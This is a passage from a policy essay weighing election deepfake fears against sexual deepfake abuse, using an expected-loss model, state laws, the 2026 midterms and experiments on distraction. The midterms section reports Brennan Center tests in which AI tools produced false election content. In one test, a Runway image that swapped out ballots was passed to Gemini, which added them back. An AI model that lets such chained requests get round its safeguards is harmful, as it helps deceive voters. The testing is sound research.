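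The election calendar probably mattered too. Legislators who feared deepfakes in the 2024 presidential election had a fixed deadline to act. After the election, that deadline had passed, and there was little evidence that AI had done the damage people feared. Five more states passed laws on political deepfakes in the year to July 2026, as the midterms approached. This is consistent with the explanation, but five states are too few to prove it.

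The 2025 turn toward these harms took place mainly in legislatures, so the explanations that fit that year badly may still be right about other institutions. Google DeepMind's September 2025 safety framework, for example, still had no category for sexual images. Its scope was severe harm from advanced models, and a scandal at a school would not have changed that scope.

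## Was the attention to elections a mistake?

Whether it was reasonable to put election deepfakes first depends on what people knew at the time. A reasonable choice could still have harmed victims of sexual abuse if it used money or attention that institutions would otherwise have given them. If victims would not have received that help anyway, even a poor choice would have left them no worse off.

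### The case for precaution

Chesney and Citron pointed out that voters can't take back their choice. A government therefore has reason to prepare for a fake that could decide an election, even if one is unlikely. Simon and Altay, who think people exaggerated the danger, accept that overreacting to AI may do less harm on average than underreacting.

How far this argument goes depends on the numbers. Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, and it allows a rough comparison between a rare disaster and a common harm. The example below is about an imaginary country, and each of these starting points is an assumption:

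- The country has 50 million adults and holds a national election every four years.
- Each election has a 1% chance of going to the wrong candidate because of a fake.
- A wrong result harms every adult equally.
- Every victim of a sexual deepfake suffers the same amount, which serves as the unit of harm.

One unit of harm here is the harm abuse does to one victim. If a wrong result does *h* units of harm to each adult, the expected loss per election is 1% of 50 million times *h*, or 500,000*h*. The loss from abuse over the same four years is the number of victims, so the two risks are equal when *h* is the number of victims divided by 500,000.

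| Victims a year (assumed) | Victims in four years | Break-even harm to each adult from a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.008, or 1/125 of a victim's harm |
| 20,000 | 80,000 | 0.16 |
| 200,000 | 800,000 | 1.6 |

The first row is a guess at the situation in 2018, when making a fake still took skill and many photographs. The last row uses about 4,000 victims per million adults a year, the rate implied by Umbach and colleagues' 2023 survey. The middle row uses a tenth of that rate.

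With 1,000 sexual deepfake victims a year, election deception is the larger risk if a wrong result harms the average adult more than 1/125 as much as a deepfake harms its victim. That seems plausible, since a government can start a war or cut people's health care. With 200,000 victims a year, a wrong result would have to harm the average adult, counting those who voted for the winner, more than 1.6 times as much as a deepfake harms its victim. A government that ended free elections might do that much harm, but an ordinary change of party would not. On these assumptions, giving priority to elections was easy to defend in 2018 but hard to defend by 2023.

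Changing the 1% matters just as much. Raising it to 10% cuts the break-even points to a tenth of those in the table, which makes the election priority much easier to justify. But if a fake had a 10% chance of deciding each of the 50 national elections that IPIE studied in 2024, and the elections were independent, the chance that no fake decided any of them would have been only about 0.5%, compared with about 60% at 1%. Nobody has shown that a fake decided any of those elections. A decisive fake could have gone unnoticed, but the lack of evidence is still a reason to doubt that the risk was as high as 10%.

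Officials in 2023 did not have the survey's results, and other figures suggested far fewer victims. The Markup's *With AI, Anyone Can Be a Victim of Nonconsensual Porn* (2024) cites an Associated Press figure of more than 143,000 new AI-generated videos in 2023. If each person appeared in about 11 videos, the average on Mr. Deepfakes, those videos would show only about 13,000 people worldwide. That would put the imaginary country well below the table's first row. DeepNude's popularity in 2019 was a reason to suspect that a count of videos missed many victims, but trusting the published figures was an understandable mistake.

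If the same budget could prevent 10% of the abuse but only 1% of the election risk, spending it on elections would be justified only if a wrong result were ten times as bad as the table suggests. The sharp fall in abuse after X restricted Grok showed that some of it was very preventable. Even someone who cared only about elections might have found better uses for the money. Simon and Altay argue that purges of voter rolls, gerrymandering and voter intimidation probably do more damage than AI.

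The calculation leaves out damage that doesn't depend on one decisive fake. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the law professor Nathaniel Persily argues that the main harm is that people can dismiss real evidence as fake, which Chesney and Citron had called the liar's dividend. Experts told the broadcaster CNA in *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) that the real harm might be deeper divisions and lost trust.

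This is a reason to give elections more weight than the example does. But warnings about fakes can themselves make people doubt real evidence, so more alarm may not help. Simon and Altay cite a US survey in which four in five people worried about AI's role in election misinformation, and those who followed more news about AI worried more. But worried people may seek out such news, so the survey doesn't prove the coverage caused the worry.

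### Did preparation keep 2024 quiet?

A warning that prevents harm can look mistaken afterwards because the harm never occurs. This prevention paradox could apply to 2024, when election officials, platforms and AI developers prepared for an "AI apocalypse" that never came, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). But people could say the same about any predicted disaster that didn't happen, so the argument needs evidence that the preparations prevented harm.

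There is some evidence that election safeguards prevented some harm. Meta's blocking of requests for pictures of candidates may have stopped some fakes. Companies also catch organised deception. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes OpenAI's report in October 2026 that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to write news stories under the names of seven invented reporters. The operatives had tried to place almost 100 stories, and legitimate outlets had already published some of them, so OpenAI acted too late to prevent all the harm.

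Fear of a backlash may have prevented more election fakes than any filter did. PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study that found campaigns were wary of generative AI because they expected the media and the public to respond badly. If the warnings of 2023 and 2024 helped create that hostility, they prevented some fakes without anyone having to block or punish them. This is probably the best argument that the warnings worked. However, The American Prospect notes that the tools were still unfamiliar to most voters, so campaigns might have been cautious anyway.

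State laws on election deepfakes probably prevented little. Larkin (2025), in *Regulating Election Deepfakes*, compared the laws of 18 states and called them "largely symbolic", with no apparent prosecutions for using manipulated media in the 2024 elections. Complete deterrence could also explain the lack of prosecutions, but prosecutors had another reason to hold back. As Stewart and Littau (2026) explain in *The Right to Lie with AI?*, the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Alvarez* strongly protects false political speech.

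New Hampshire charged the man behind the fake Biden calls with 26 crimes, including voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. BABL AI's *Individual Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls*, a company blog post, reports that he was acquitted in June 2025 and still refuses to pay his $6 million federal fine. The best-known case therefore gave others little reason to fear prison for similar fakes.

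By 2026 officials had started to use the newer laws. Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) describes a state investigation, opened that July, into ads attacking Representative Janelle Bynum. One showed Bynum and the governor with glowing red eyes, chasing frightened children. The man under investigation argued that nobody could think the ads were real. Oregon's law had not deterred him, though he may have thought it didn't cover such absurd ads. In October, CBS News' *Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case* (2026) reported on a dispute in Colorado.

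Federal prosecutors had moved faster on sexual images. In May 2026, a year after the Take It Down Act became law, they charged two men under it with using AI to make nude pictures and videos of female celebrities (Offenhartz, 2026, *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online*).

### The midterms as a test

The US midterms of November 2026 are a better test of whether precautions protected the 2024 results, because some safeguards had weakened and campaigns had become less cautious. Between February and August, Ahmed and others at the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, tested popular AI tools, and every one produced convincing false election content. When they repeated the image tests in October, Google's Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused in April, although some of the text was garbled.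 ChatGPT had improved and now answered election-fraud requests with cartoons.

Some of the remaining safeguards were easy to defeat. When the testers asked Runway's image tool for a picture of someone tampering with postal ballots, it made the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. They then uploaded the picture to Gemini and asked it to add the ballots, and it did.

Deck (2026) reports that political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, which implies that they spent only about $60,000 in 2024. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party bought 90% of the 2026 ads. The Express Tribune (2026) describes one from the party's Senate campaign committee, in which an AI-generated version of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, read out posts that he had written years before. A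 small label in the corner identified the video as AI-generated.

Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that the ads did not sway voters. The Republicans lost heavily, but that alone doesn't prove the ads had no effect, since the party might have done even worse without them. Talarico won his Senate race despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates, but this is also weak evidence, because parties tend to attack opponents who have a good chance of winning.

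Still, if precautions had protected the 2024 results, such a large rise in AI advertising two years later should have had some visible effect. Precautions probably reduced the number of fakes in 2024, but they are less likely to have changed who won. The midterms are a poorer test of the danger Chesney and Citron feared most, because an ad that a party pays for and labels is very different from an anonymous recording released two days before a vote.

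Kapoor and Narayanan's view that demand limits misinformation explains only part of this. It applies to posts that people seek out and share, and it implies that blocking requests for fakes would prevent little harm. But campaigns pay to show ads to people who did not ask for them. For the midterm ads, the weak effect of political advertising in general is a better explanation.

### Did other victims lose out?

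Simon and Altay argue that an excessive focus on AI's threat to elections risks obscuring the harassment of women and minorities, including with fake nudes. This would be a case of crowding out, in which attention to one risk reduces the attention or money given to another. Simon and Altay do not measure whether the focus on elections reduced help for harassed women and minorities.

To show that worry about elections drew attention away from harms to private individuals, a researcher would have to work out what institutions would have done without that worry. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) applies this standard to a similar complaint, that discussion of AI causing human extinction distracts from present harms. One version is that such discussion increased hype and investment in AI, which drew attention away from those harms. But the success of ChatGPT is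 a simpler explanation for the investment, and more investment would not necessarily stop anyone from addressing present harms.

The complaint about elections also depends on the unproven assumption that victims would have received the resources otherwise. DARPA planned its largest annual budget for media forensics before deepfakes existed, and it is hard to imagine the agency funding a helpline for victims instead if its officials had cared less about disinformation.

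The best experiments on distraction also concern extinction and similar catastrophes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a catastrophic threat, another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep differences in writing style from affecting the results. Participants then rated various outcomes of AI on measures including likelihood and importance.

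The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophes by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points. The second experiment found weak evidence of distraction. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment.

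These results are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among the risks of AI. They do not settle whether one risk takes money from another, because a participant can rate two harms as very serious, but a funder cannot spend the same grant money on both. Hoes and Gilardi also counted misinformation and deepfake pornography together as immediate harms, so they did not test whether concern about elections displaces concern about sexual abuse. Five headlines are also a weak substitute for years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that discusses the experiments, also concludes that they leave questions about funding and regulation open.

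State legislatures provide mixed evidence. In 2024 they passed many laws on both political and sexual deepfakes, which suggests that work on the political bills still left time for the others. They shifted toward sexual deepfakes in 2025, after the presidential election. Elections could have been crowding out the issue until then, but the scandals of the previous two years could also explain the shift.

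### How one concern helped another in Michigan

In Michigan, concern about political deepfakes seems to have helped victims of sexual ones. Penelope Tsernoglou, a Democratic state representative, was the lead sponsor of bills from autumn 2023 that required campaigns to label AI-made ads and political deepfakes. Axios' *Author of Michigan's deepfake bill wants to also ban AI porn* (2024) reports that she was working on legislation against deepfake pornography before the Swift images spread in January 2024.

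In May 2024, a Michigan House committee unanimously approved bills on sexual deepfakes. The bills would let victims sue and would create criminal penalties, which could be harsher if there were aggravating factors. According to Michigan Public's *Bills to criminalize sexually explicit AI images passed out of committee* (2024), political deepfakes had prompted the bills. That link is plausible, because a legislator who has already defined a deepfake for one bill can more easily write the next.

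Elections were not the only influence. When the full House passed the bills almost unanimously, Public Citizen cited the fake nudes of more than 30 girls at a New Jersey high school and noted that Tsernoglou chaired the House Elections Committee. Public Citizen campaigns on both sexual and election deepfakes, so its work on one may have given it contacts and experience useful for the other.

The order in which laws passed still mattered to victims. Michigan's governor did not sign bills against intimate deepfakes until August 2025 (State of Michigan, *Whitmer Signs Bills to Protect Michiganders from Sexual Exploitation*, 2025), some time after the state adopted a law on political deepfakes. But there is no evidence that work on elections caused the delay, and the later bills might have taken even longer without the concern about political deepfakes.

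Simon and Altay give a similar example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Many people spoke of an "infodemic" of false information. There was little evidence for one, but the idea brought different groups together to work on shared problems. An exaggerated fear of election deepfakes could have had the same benefit.

Attention to elections most plausibly displaced attention to sexual abuse where time was limited and the same people could have worked on either harm. At the 2019 House hearing, members had only a few minutes each for questions, and most did not ask about sexual abuse. Computer scientists who spent years improving face-swap detectors could instead have worked on defences against nudification. Victims probably lost some attention in these cases, but nobody can measure how much without knowing what those people would otherwise have done.
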